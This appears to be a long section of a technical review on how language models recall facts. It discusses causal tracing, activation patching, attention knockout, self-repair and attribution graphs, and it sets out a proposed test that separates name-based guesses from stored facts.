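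Of these explanations, the detour and the averaging problem seem the most plausible for the name-bias prompts, because both could be true even if the name is important. One test would be to give later positions the vectors of a German name, instead of blocking their attention, and see whether the answer changes from "Japan" to "Germany".

### Newer experiments on guesses

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 about 12,293 facts. They blocked attention from later words to the subject and measured how much the whole distribution of predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its distribution changed more than the average for correct answers, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city with which he has strong links. They called the other wrong answers unassociated.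 LLaMA-3-8B gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated wrong answers.

Patching the subject's vectors affected associated wrong answers about as much as correct ones, and unassociated wrong answers much less. Blocking attention gave similar results, but Cheang and colleagues point out that these are partly circular, because they had used attention blocking to define the groups. The patching results are more independent, and they suggest that a strong effect at the subject means the model is using a learned association with it, whether or not the association gives the right answer.

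This matters for PrISM because a large fall after knockout then doesn't prove that the model recalled the requested fact. But Obama's link to Chicago is about a particular man, not a guess from the form of his name. The experiment doesn't separate name-based guesses from other wrong answers, and such guesses could fall into either group, depending on how strongly the name influences the model.

Whether the model recognizes the subject may matter too. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified features in the vector at a name's last token, some active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. Strengthening a "known" feature for a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer. If the usual extraction heads are also less active for unfamiliar names, that would help explain why GPT-2 XL seems to extract so little from the invented names in PrISM.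 This link is speculative because the two studies used different methods.

The most direct intervention on guesses from names comes from pharmacology, where the ending of a drug's name often indicates its class. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, found that language models treat the invented drug "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because of its ending. To measure how much a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name, they compared four versions of the name:

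| | Real ending | Invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Real stem** | RR, such as "ampicillin" | RN |
| **Invented stem** | NR, such as "dimicillin" | NN, such as "dimiglimto" |

If p is the probability of the right description of the drug, the total influence of the name is p(RR) − p(NN). It splits into three parts:

- ending alone: p(NR) − p(NN)
- stem alone: p(RN) − p(NN)
- whole name: p(RR) − p(NR) − p(RN) + p(NN)

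The parts add up to the total. The third part is the comparison that Nanda and colleagues applied to neurons. In a multiple-choice test of 653 drugs, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the name's ending for 120 drugs and on the whole name for 115. For 384 drugs, the real name had no reliable advantage over a nonsense word.

Mo and colleagues then used activation patching, running the model on a nonsense name and replacing one activation with its value from the run with a real ending. The target's probability rose most when they patched the last subject token in roughly layers 2 to 10 or the final position in later layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. In a version of that model trained on medical text, the effect peaked at 17.6 percentage points for the last subject token, in layer 4, and at 27.3 points for the final position, in layer 25.

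A guess from the form of a name can therefore look much like factual recall under activation patching, because both follow the same sequence from the subject's last token to the final position. The two could be told apart by comparing activations patched from a real drug name with those from an invented name with the same ending. The effects were almost the same for drugs the model recognized mainly by their endings, but the real name's activations had a larger effect for drugs that depended on the whole name.

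The last subject token normally contains part of the name's ending, so restoring an early state there restores the cue itself. The experiment doesn't show whether MLP layers must process the cue before later heads can use it, so the result is consistent with both routes. The severing test that Meng and colleagues used would be the natural next step.

The clear peak also contrasts with the flat result for heuristics in PrISM. One likely reason is that Mo and colleagues patched only cases where the real name raised the target's probability by more than 10 percentage points over the nonsense name, which guarantees that the name matters. They also changed only the informative part of the name instead of adding noise to all of it. The newer models and the strict conventions of drug names may have contributed too. Saynova and colleagues could make their test more comparable by keeping only prompts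 where replacing, for example, a Japanese name with a German one substantially lowers the probability of "Japan".

Models trained on artificial biographies would allow a cleaner comparison for people. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created 20,000 fictional people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and let the surname determine the attribute with an adjustable probability. As this link got stronger, several methods, including linear probes of the model's internal vectors, got worse at detecting false answers. They didn't use activation patching or knockout, but their design supplies the labels that have to be inferred in PrISM. When someone in the training data has an unusual birthplace for their surname, a model that gives it correctly can't have got it from the surname. The model also can't be recalling a fact about a person it has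 never encountered if it gives the surname's usual birthplace for them.

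## Do the results hold in other architectures?

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2, all released in 2023 or earlier. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing and two related tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They tested each model on 100 CounterFact statements that it completes correctly.

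In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered much of the answer's probability, as in the original experiments. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs at that token also had a large effect, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B the effect was more pronounced for attention than for the MLP layers.

The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models and one LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model. Each behaved like the family it came from, so the difference probably arises before this extra training.

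Architecture may not be the cause. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, and none of these separated the two groups. LLaMA and Qwen use the same variant of attention but fall in different groups. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large, unlike in the rest of its family. Differences in training may explain as much as differences in design.

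### Three tests of early attention

If early attention matters so much in Qwen, severing it (keeping its output at the noisy value) should remove much of the effect of restoring a state. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
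| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 0% | 84% |

By this test, Qwen looks much like LLaMA, and attention matters most in GPT-2 XL.

To choose the layers, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If e(i) is the normalized effect of layer i and L the number of layers, then

G = Σ_i Σ_j |e(i) − e(j)| / (2L · Σ_i e(i)).

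With four layers, G ranges from 0, when their effects are equal, to 0.75, when one layer has the entire effect. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer. But multiplying every effect by 100 leaves G unchanged, so a high G doesn't show that attention contributes more than the MLP layers.

Choe and colleagues concluded that severing doesn't suppress attention properly, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. For a third test, they therefore repeated an experiment by Geva and colleagues, setting attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, this time in five consecutive layers.

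They scored the results with a more lenient attributes rate, which also counts a token as related to the subject if its meaning is close to that of one of the words from Wikipedia. They measured closeness with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. For example, "laptop" matches "computer" (0.71), but "cinema" doesn't match "movie" (0.68).

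Removing early MLP outputs caused a large drop in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, removing early attention outputs also caused a large drop. The paper plots the drops but doesn't state their sizes. The pattern is less clear in the larger set of models. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in this test but not in the restoration test. Both types of layer mattered in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results.

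Choe and colleagues take the third test as confirmation that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers. But the test differs from severing in too many ways to settle the conflict. It starts from a clean run instead of a noisy one, uses zeros instead of noisy outputs, and always removes five layers. It also measures the words in the subject's vector instead of the probability of the answer. Any of these differences could have reversed the result. Severing the same five layers and scoring the answer in both tests would have made the comparison fairer.

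Like the original attributes rate, the more lenient version can also count guesses from the name.

### Gathering the name or storing the fact

The three results are compatible if early attention in Qwen gathers the parts of the name and the MLP layers then look up the subject. Restoring a clean attention output would have a large effect because it would restore the gathered name. Severing attention would have little effect if the restored state already contained the name, but severing the MLP layers would still prevent the lookup. Removing early attention from a clean run would keep the rest of the name from reaching the last token, so the related words would disappear.

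Nanda and colleagues found a similar split between attention and MLP layers in Pythia-2.8B. The MLP layers did the lookup, but removing attention in either of the first two layers was very damaging. Qwen's gathering may happen in fewer layers, which would make it easier to remove with a five-layer window.

Single-token subjects are a problem for this explanation, since there is nothing to gather. Choe and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with such subjects, and early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen and its DeepSeek version than in GPT models. They conclude that the difference comes from the model rather than from long names.

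But an attention head can also attend from a token to that same token. It then writes a transformed copy of the token's vector into the residual stream, and restoring that output in the noisy run brings back information about the clean token. The effect could therefore be large even if the head stored no fact. In this experiment, the effect also grew at the word after the subject in all four models, so some of the relevant processing may happen after the name.

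In either case, early attention at the last subject token writes to the subject's own position, and a later head still has to carry the result to the final position, so it is not evidence for the direct token route. It does make one of the standard tests harder to interpret. If a head at "Ong" attends to "Ong" itself and writes "Singapore" there, removing the early MLP updates could leave the answer intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that later heads had read the bare token.

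A better test for enrichment would remove both kinds of update. A researcher could also let the last subject token attend only to itself in the early layers, to find out what early attention does. If the related words then disappeared for long names but not for single-token names, gathering would be the likely explanation.

### Stopping all updates to the subject

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used an intervention that doesn't depend on whether attention or MLP layers process the subject. They took the vectors at the subject's positions after a given layer and supplied them to every later layer, so that neither attention nor MLP updates could change them further. They then looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and the model still gave the right answer.

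They tested 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The earliest sufficient layer averaged 4.6 in Llama, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, and 8.0 in Qwen3, which has 36. Raw embeddings were rarely sufficient. This extends the experiment in which Geva and colleagues gave later heads early versions of the name, with the advantage of testing the answer itself for each prompt. The earlier caveat about raw embeddings still applies.

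The researchers also tested which of the early layers were necessary:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and on the same prompt about Bill Gates.
2. Pass the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel" through selected layers only.
3. In the skipped layers, use the vectors from the Gates run.
4. Skip as many layers as possible while the model still answers "German".

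The remaining path averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen3. At least one layer could be skipped in 33% of the Llama cases and 79% of the Qwen3 cases. When the search could use later layers, it found a different path for about 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen3.

As with self-repair, removing several early layers may therefore leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses those layers. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use the alternative paths without an intervention, since the paths could be leftovers from training.

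One result from Hochman and colleagues is compatible with the direct token route. In about 15% of the paths, the model needed clean information about the subject to reach later positions in layer 0, where attention heads can read only the raw embeddings. They had not expected this, because no layer could have looked up the attribute by then. The heads might be moving an association with the name to later positions, or copying parts of the name so that a lookup can happen there. Replacing only the first name or only the surname in layer 0 would help distinguish these explanations.

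The model may again be guessing on some prompts, since it could easily infer Angela Merkel's mother tongue from her name. Applying the name filter from PrISM would show whether the model needs fewer layers for facts it can guess.

### When the subject isn't a written name

Replacing a subject's name with an image removes the name's tokens. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching. In all the language models tested, the important components were early MLP and attention layers at the subject's tokens and middle to late layers at the last positions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same two sites when an image replaced the name.

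If the image contains no writing, later heads have no name token to read the answer from. The early site therefore can't be just a by-product of text tokens, although a model could still guess, for example, a person's nationality from their appearance.

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 that also accepts speech, which is split into units of sound. With written prompts, causal tracing gave nearly the same pattern as in the original Llama 2. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, though some remained around the subject.

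This might mean that SpiritLM relies on associations with written tokens, but there are simpler explanations. The synthetic speech may have distorted some names, and the researchers had to estimate which sounds belonged to the subject. Modica and colleagues also suspect that the model represents speech and text differently.

Even for written names, the middle tokens can matter more than the last one. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), early MLP layers again mattered in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but patching the middle tokens of a drug group's name had a much larger effect than patching its last token. An experiment that intervenes only at the last token could miss most of the lookup.

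### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the MLP in each layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, from June 2026, tests two such models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token, while Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two.

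The researchers measured Δ, the logit difference between the true answer and one false answer, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They added noise to the subject's embeddings and restored the combined output of one layer's experts at the final position. They used 128 CounterFact prompts per model to select the best layer and an expert that was often active there, and another 128 to measure the effects.

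| Increase in Δ after restoring | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| All active experts in the layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| The selected expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| The selected expert, minus the average for other active experts | 0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but the two together beat randomly chosen pairs by 0.30 logits. Even in Qwen3 the effect was modest, since restoring the expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

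The researchers patched only the final position, so they didn't test whether experts at the subject's tokens had enriched the name. The model could also have answered the Virginia example by copying, since the answer is part of the subject.

Giving the Qwen3 expert the update from another fact lowered Δ slightly (by 0.03) instead of raising it by 0.46, so the expert doesn't just restore a general ability to answer. But the other fact usually differed in its relation as well as its subject. Swapping the updates for two people's nationalities would show whether the expert responds to the individual.

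Repeating the MLP removal test at the subject's tokens would need extra care in mixture-of-experts models. Changing the vector in one layer can make later routers select different experts, and that alone could change the answer. Holding the selection fixed, as the researchers did when they patched individual experts, would avoid this.

### Roles during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model. For 160 facts, they worked backwards from each output token and kept the components whose estimated contribution exceeded a threshold. Between the first snapshot and the finished model, the number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and the number active only for the answers to particular facts rose from 11 to 99.

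Few of these fact-specific heads kept their role between the last snapshot and the finished model. The overlap between the two sets was 0.2, where 1 would mean they were identical. This is less surprising given that the model had read about 0.8 trillion tokens at the last snapshot and 2.7 trillion by the end.

MLP layers mostly stayed in general roles. Hakimi and colleagues point out, however, that their method favours this outcome because it treats each MLP layer as one component, though the layer contains thousands of neurons that could specialise in different facts.

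The study provides only indirect evidence about the two routes. It used no patching or knockout, and a head that becomes active for one answer could be reading either an enriched vector or a name token. The snapshots would allow a more direct test. If a model guesses someone's country from their name early in training and learns the fact later, applying patching and knockout to snapshots from before and after it learns the fact should show whether the route changes.

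### Larger and newer models

The largest dense models (those without a router) in these studies have 14 billion parameters. Mixtral is the largest model overall, with about 47 billion, but its tests covered only the final position. Qwen3 is the newest model family in the tests on general facts. The drug-name experiments by Mo and colleagues included the slightly newer OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

The standard tests don't work in their usual form on some newer architectures. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse the attention keys and values that earlier layers computed. As *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) explains, later computation therefore never uses the vectors at non-final positions from layer 23 onward. Patching the subject's vector at layer 30 would have no effect, whatever information it contained, and a researcher could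 mistake this for evidence that the model had finished processing the subject by then.

Attention knockout can't be used in some layers of Qwen3.5-2B, because they merge all the previous tokens into a single running state and so have no separate connection from the final position to "Ong" to block. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) therefore uses activation patching for this model. The facts it tested were given in the prompt, such as a dog's name being Pepper. Patching the word "dog" in the question had no effect, while patching "Pepper" transferred the answer completely until the late layers. The same method could test stored facts in Qwen3.5-2B by replacing the vectors at one person's name with those from another person's name.

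## How can the tests be combined when both routes run at once?

A model may use both routes for the same answer. The embedding of "Ong" can stay in the residual stream while MLP layers add facts about Thomas Ong to it, so late attention heads can draw on either. If one route is enough to produce "Singapore", cutting the other doesn't change the answer. A researcher who makes only that cut may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the route they cut.

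### Cutting and restoring

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an example in which two components, A and B, feed into a third. Cutting A means patching its value from a corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether A is necessary for the answer. Restoring A means patching its clean value into the corrupted run, which tests whether A is sufficient.

If the third component needs both inputs (A AND B), cutting either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back because the other is still corrupted. If it needs only one (A OR B), restoring either one brings the answer back, and cutting only one has no effect because the other is still intact. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, the adder, in which each input contributes separately.

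| How A and B combine | Cut only A | Restore only A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Answer lost | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Answer returns |
| Adder | Part of the effect lost | Part of the effect returns |

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses both directions to tell the three cases apart. Most automated searches for the important parts of a network rely on cutting, so they tend to miss OR combinations. A single neuron can compute OR as 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), where x and y are each 0 or 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tried three search methods on a toy transformer that computes OR this way, and none found both inputs.

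Factual recall probably combines its parts in more than one way. The enriched-subject route is a chain of AND steps, because it fails if any stage fails. The two routes together may act like an OR, where either is enough, or like an adder, where their contributions sum. Removing early MLP outputs could then leave the answer intact even though the enriched-subject route needs them. Restoring the vector at the last subject token doesn't separate the routes either, because it restores both the token's identity and the facts about the person.

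### Two routes that add up

Suppose that without either route, "Singapore" trails the best alternative by 1 logit. The enriched-subject route adds 4 logits to its lead and the direct token route adds 3, so it normally leads by 6. To measure how the routes combine, a researcher can cut each one, then both, and calculate

interaction = fall with both cut − fall with only the enriched-subject route cut − fall with only the direct token route cut.

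The interaction is zero if the two routes' contributions are additive. It is positive if each route can replace the other and negative if each depends on the other. The table assumes that there are only two candidate answers.

| Route cut | Lead in logits | Probability of "Singapore" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.8% | Singapore |
| Enriched-subject | 2 | 88.1% | Singapore |
| Direct token | 3 | 95.3% | Singapore |
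| Both | −1 | 26.9% | The alternative |
| Interaction | 7 − 4 − 3 = 0 | 72.9 − 11.7 − 4.5 = 56.7 points | |

The two routes' contributions add in logits, but in probability they look much more like an OR, where either route alone is enough, because a probability near 100% barely changes when the answer's lead shrinks from 6 logits to 3. Most published knockout results are falls in probability, so for a confident answer, a fall of 5% is compatible with a route that contributes several logits.

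### When later layers make up for the loss

The example assumes that the rest of the model behaves as before, which is often untrue. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the final position, they compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, using replacement outputs from 15 other prompts.

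For most layers and prompts, the total effect of a cut was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because a cut can also remove information that later layers use. McGrath and colleagues then repeated the attribution after each cut to see which layers had changed. In one example, after they cut attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more than before.

Late MLP layers responded too. Some of them normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted that answer was cut. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. On this dataset, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response after cuts in layer 23 of 32.

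This model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. One earlier theory, that models learn this robustness from dropout, therefore can't explain these results.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, cut individual attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. They define self-repair as

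change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mainly in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. The later layers sometimes made up for almost none of the loss, while in other cases the answer's logit rose after the head was removed. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by assuming it always restores a fixed share, such as 70%.

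Some self-repair comes from layer normalization, which usually amplifies the rest of the final vector once the head's output is gone, rather than from another component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate this part at around 30% but treat the number as a rough guide. Their paper describes it once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair.

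A few MLP neurons account for much of the rest. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the helpful neurons change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful in more than 16% of cases, so disabling a fixed list of neurons wouldn't prevent self-repair.

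### The same example with self-repair

Now suppose later components restore 70% of whatever a cut removes. Cutting the enriched-subject route then lowers the lead by 1.2 logits instead of 4, and cutting the direct token route lowers it by 0.9 instead of 3. The effect of cutting both routes depends on where the repair comes from.

| Route cut | No self-repair | The remaining route makes the repair | Other components make the repair |
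|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Enriched-subject | 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Direct token | 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | 3.9 |
| Interaction | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |

In the third column, heads that read the name's tokens might contribute more when the looked-up answer is missing, and vice versa. Cutting both routes prevents this compensation, so the double cut measures their combined contribution. In the last column, the repair might come from late MLP layers that stop suppressing the answer. "Singapore" then stays well ahead after every cut, and the interaction is zero. A researcher could easily conclude that neither route matters much, although together they supply 7 logits.

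Direct logit attribution helps detect the repair by showing which components' contributions change after the cut. In the normal run, the heads that read the enriched vector contribute 4 logits. After the cut they contribute nothing, and the contributions of other components rise by a total of 2.8. If the researcher repeats the cut while holding all later components and the normalization scale at their values from the normal run, the lead falls by the full 4 logits. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization or using path patching for similar reasons. They also advise against replacing activations with zeros, because this can drastically change the size of the final vector.

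This check covers only what components write at the final position. It would miss repair at the subject's position, where a later MLP layer might look up the person after an earlier one has failed to. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can often answer correctly with some of their early layers bypassed, so it is worth testing for this repair with a separate check of the vector that the late heads read.

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is if it contributes a lot but later layers fully compensate when it is removed. For the two routes, the choice of measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. The direct contribution better measures where the answer came from in a normal run. The total effect shows whether the model could still have produced the answer without that source.

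### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path goes from "Dallas" to Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Another connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", without going through Texas.

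Both paths were found with an attribution graph, a map of which parts of the model's computation contribute to which others on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It trains a substitute for the MLP layers made of features, units that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas". With the attention weights and normalization held fixed, each feature's effect on later features and on the output is linear, so the graph can show each effect as a single number.

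The graph's starting points include the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. A connection from a token's embedding straight to the answer's logit passes through attention heads but no MLP layer. For the token "Ong" and the answer "Singapore", such a connection would be the direct token route. The Dallas shortcut starts from features instead, so an MLP layer has already processed the word. It is therefore an example of two routes to one answer, but not of a model reading the answer off bare tokens.

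Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then took "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The identity of the state therefore affects the answer, as the two-step path requires.

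The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which does more than remove them. Suppose the "Texas" features add 4 logits to "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3. Setting the features to −2 times their normal value would turn the 4 into −8, for a total of −5, so the model would stop answering "Austin" even with the shortcut intact. Setting them to zero would leave the shortcut's 3 logits, apart from any self-repair. Some of the swaps to places that aren't US states also needed a stronger intervention before the answer changed.

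Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception". For example, when a model is asked for Michael Jordan's sport, features for Jordan and a general path triggered by the word "sport" both make "basketball" more likely. This resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B.

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest substitute produced the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. Each graph corrects the remaining differences with error terms that nobody can interpret. Researchers also prune the graphs, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, which could include a weak second route.

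Fixing the attention weights also hides why a head attends where it does. The graph shows only what the head carries from one position to another. When the model had to complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by directing attention. Part of a person's name could do the same, as in the two-head solution for the crossed athletes, where one name switches off a head.

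For questions with several steps, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that direct paths to the answer matter more in weaker models and when the question is harder. If the same is true of single facts, results from GPT-2 XL may overstate the importance of such paths in stronger models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by leaving out any question whose starting subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

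That precaution can't work for a simple fact, because a model can recall a person's citizenship only if its training data included it. But a researcher can choose people whose names suggest the wrong country, so that guessing from the name and recalling the fact give different answers.

### A combined test

The following test is assembled from published methods, and nobody has run it as a whole. It uses prompts such as "[name] is a citizen of" and two countries, with the measure

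D = logit of "Japan" − logit of "Brazil".

1. Choose three groups: well-known Japanese citizens with Japanese names, well-known Brazilians with Japanese names, and invented people with Japanese names. Keep the real people only if the model names the right country for most paraphrases of the prompt, and drop prompts that produce the same country when "He" or "She" replaces the name. Match the two groups of real people for page views, name length in tokens and the size of the correct answer's lead.
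2. Replace the first name, the surname and then both with names from a third country, such as Germany, and measure D each time. This shows which part of the name suggests Japan and whether the whole name has an effect beyond that of its parts.
3. Use direct logit attribution to find the extracting heads, which are the heads at the final position that contribute most to D from the name's tokens.
4. Cut each route, then both, by changing only the value inputs of these heads. Keep their attention weights and normalization scales from the normal run.
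5. Make each cut twice, first with all later components held at their normal values and then with those components free to respond. The difference between the two results is the self-repair. A fresh attribution after the free run shows which components are responsible.
6. Check for leakage. With both routes cut, D should be close to its value for the German name. If it isn't, stop the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, starting in the first layer, and repeat the test.

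The fourth step requires cutting one route without cutting the other. The vector at a name token is the sum of an early part t, the vector after one layer, and a later part e, everything that subsequent layers have added. The replacements for these parts, t₀ and e₀, come from a German name with the same number of tokens.

| Route cut | Vector given to the extracting heads |
|---|---|
| None | t + e |
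| Enriched-subject | t + e₀ |
| Direct token | t₀ + e |
| Both | t₀ + e₀ |

Using raw embeddings for t would match the definition of the direct token route more closely, but experiments by Geva and colleagues suggest that later heads can't use them for any word. That version is still worth running for comparison.

With the attention weights and scales fixed, a head's output is the sum of the contributions from each part, so the two cuts can't interact within a head. They also can't interact anywhere else while the later components are frozen. Any interaction in the free runs must therefore come from later components responding to the cuts.

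### A worked example

Suppose the German name gives D = 0. The Japanese name's early part adds 2 for everyone. The later part adds 5 for Japanese citizens, −5 for Brazilians and 0.5 for invented people. Without self-repair, the test would give these values of D:

| Route cut | Japanese citizen | Brazilian with a Japanese name | Invented person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | −3 | 2.5 |
| Enriched-subject | 2 | 2 | 2 |
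| Direct token | 5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the Japanese citizen, "Japan" stays ahead until the researcher cuts both routes, so from the model's answers alone, either route appears sufficient. The Brazilian is more informative because the two routes support different answers. Cutting the enriched-subject route changes the answer from "Brazil" to "Japan", while cutting the direct token route makes the model more confident of "Brazil".

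The change to "Japan" is also evidence that the patch did more than damage the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage alone can move a logit difference towards zero, because it makes all the answers more equally likely. Damage could explain a move from −3 to 0, but it is unlikely to put "Japan" 2 logits ahead. The researcher should still look at the two logits separately.

Self-repair could hide the change. If later components restored 70% of the loss, D would move only from −3 to −1.5, and the model would still answer "Brazil". With the later components frozen, D would move to 2.

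### What each hypothesis predicts

For the real people in the test, the prompt's wording alone doesn't produce the answer, so the table covers only explanations that involve the name.

| Hypothesis | Japanese citizens | Brazilians with Japanese names | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched-subject route only, with stored facts | Cutting it removes the lead of "Japan" | Cutting it removes the lead of "Brazil" but doesn't put "Japan" ahead | The name gives "Japan" no advantage |
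| Enriched-subject route only, with stored facts and guesses from names | Same | Same | Cutting it removes the advantage of "Japan" |
| Direct token route only | Cutting it removes the lead of "Japan" | The model usually answers "Japan", so few people qualify for this group | Cutting it removes the advantage of "Japan" |
| Both routes, with the direct one carrying the name's usual country | Each cut reduces the lead, and cutting both removes it | Cutting the enriched-subject route favours "Japan", and cutting the direct token route favours "Brazil" | Cutting the direct token route removes most of the advantage |

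The routes could also carry different content than the table assumes. For example, an attention head might store a link between one famous Brazilian's rare surname and Brazil. The direct token route would then produce the right answer for this person, and cutting it would remove the lead of "Brazil".

Making the four versions of the vector again with the swapped names from the second step would help identify such cases. If the later part holds a fact about one person, its contribution should shrink when either part of the name changes. If it holds a guess based on the surname, switching to another Japanese first name should make little difference. The same comparison for the early part would show whether the direct token route depends on one rare token or on any name that sounds Japanese.

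### Results that would leave the question open

The combinations t + e₀ and t₀ + e never occur in a normal run. If the early part seems to contribute nothing, the model may not use the direct token route, or the heads may be unable to read the token out of an unnatural vector. Facts whose answer appears in the name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch, would be a useful control. If replacing the later part stops the model from producing even "Apple", the same failure for nationality is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direct route.

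Later layers can erase the token's early contribution. Suppose the early part adds 2 to D, and later layers write −2 to cancel it and +5 for a stored fact. The normal total is 5, so the token has no net effect. But replacing the early part lowers D to 3, because the −2 is still there, and this looks like a working direct token route. The researcher can check whether the later part contains a negative copy of the early part, but a partial match would be hard to interpret.

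The result can depend on where the early part ends. For example, the early part might contribute 2 if it ends after one layer and 6 if it ends after five. The extra 4 could come from a very early lookup, or from MLP layers that re-encode the token in a form late heads can use. The name swaps would be evidence for a lookup if the extra 4 required both parts of the name. If it depended on the surname alone, the test would not show whether the MLP layers had derived a likely country from the surname or only re-encoded the surname.

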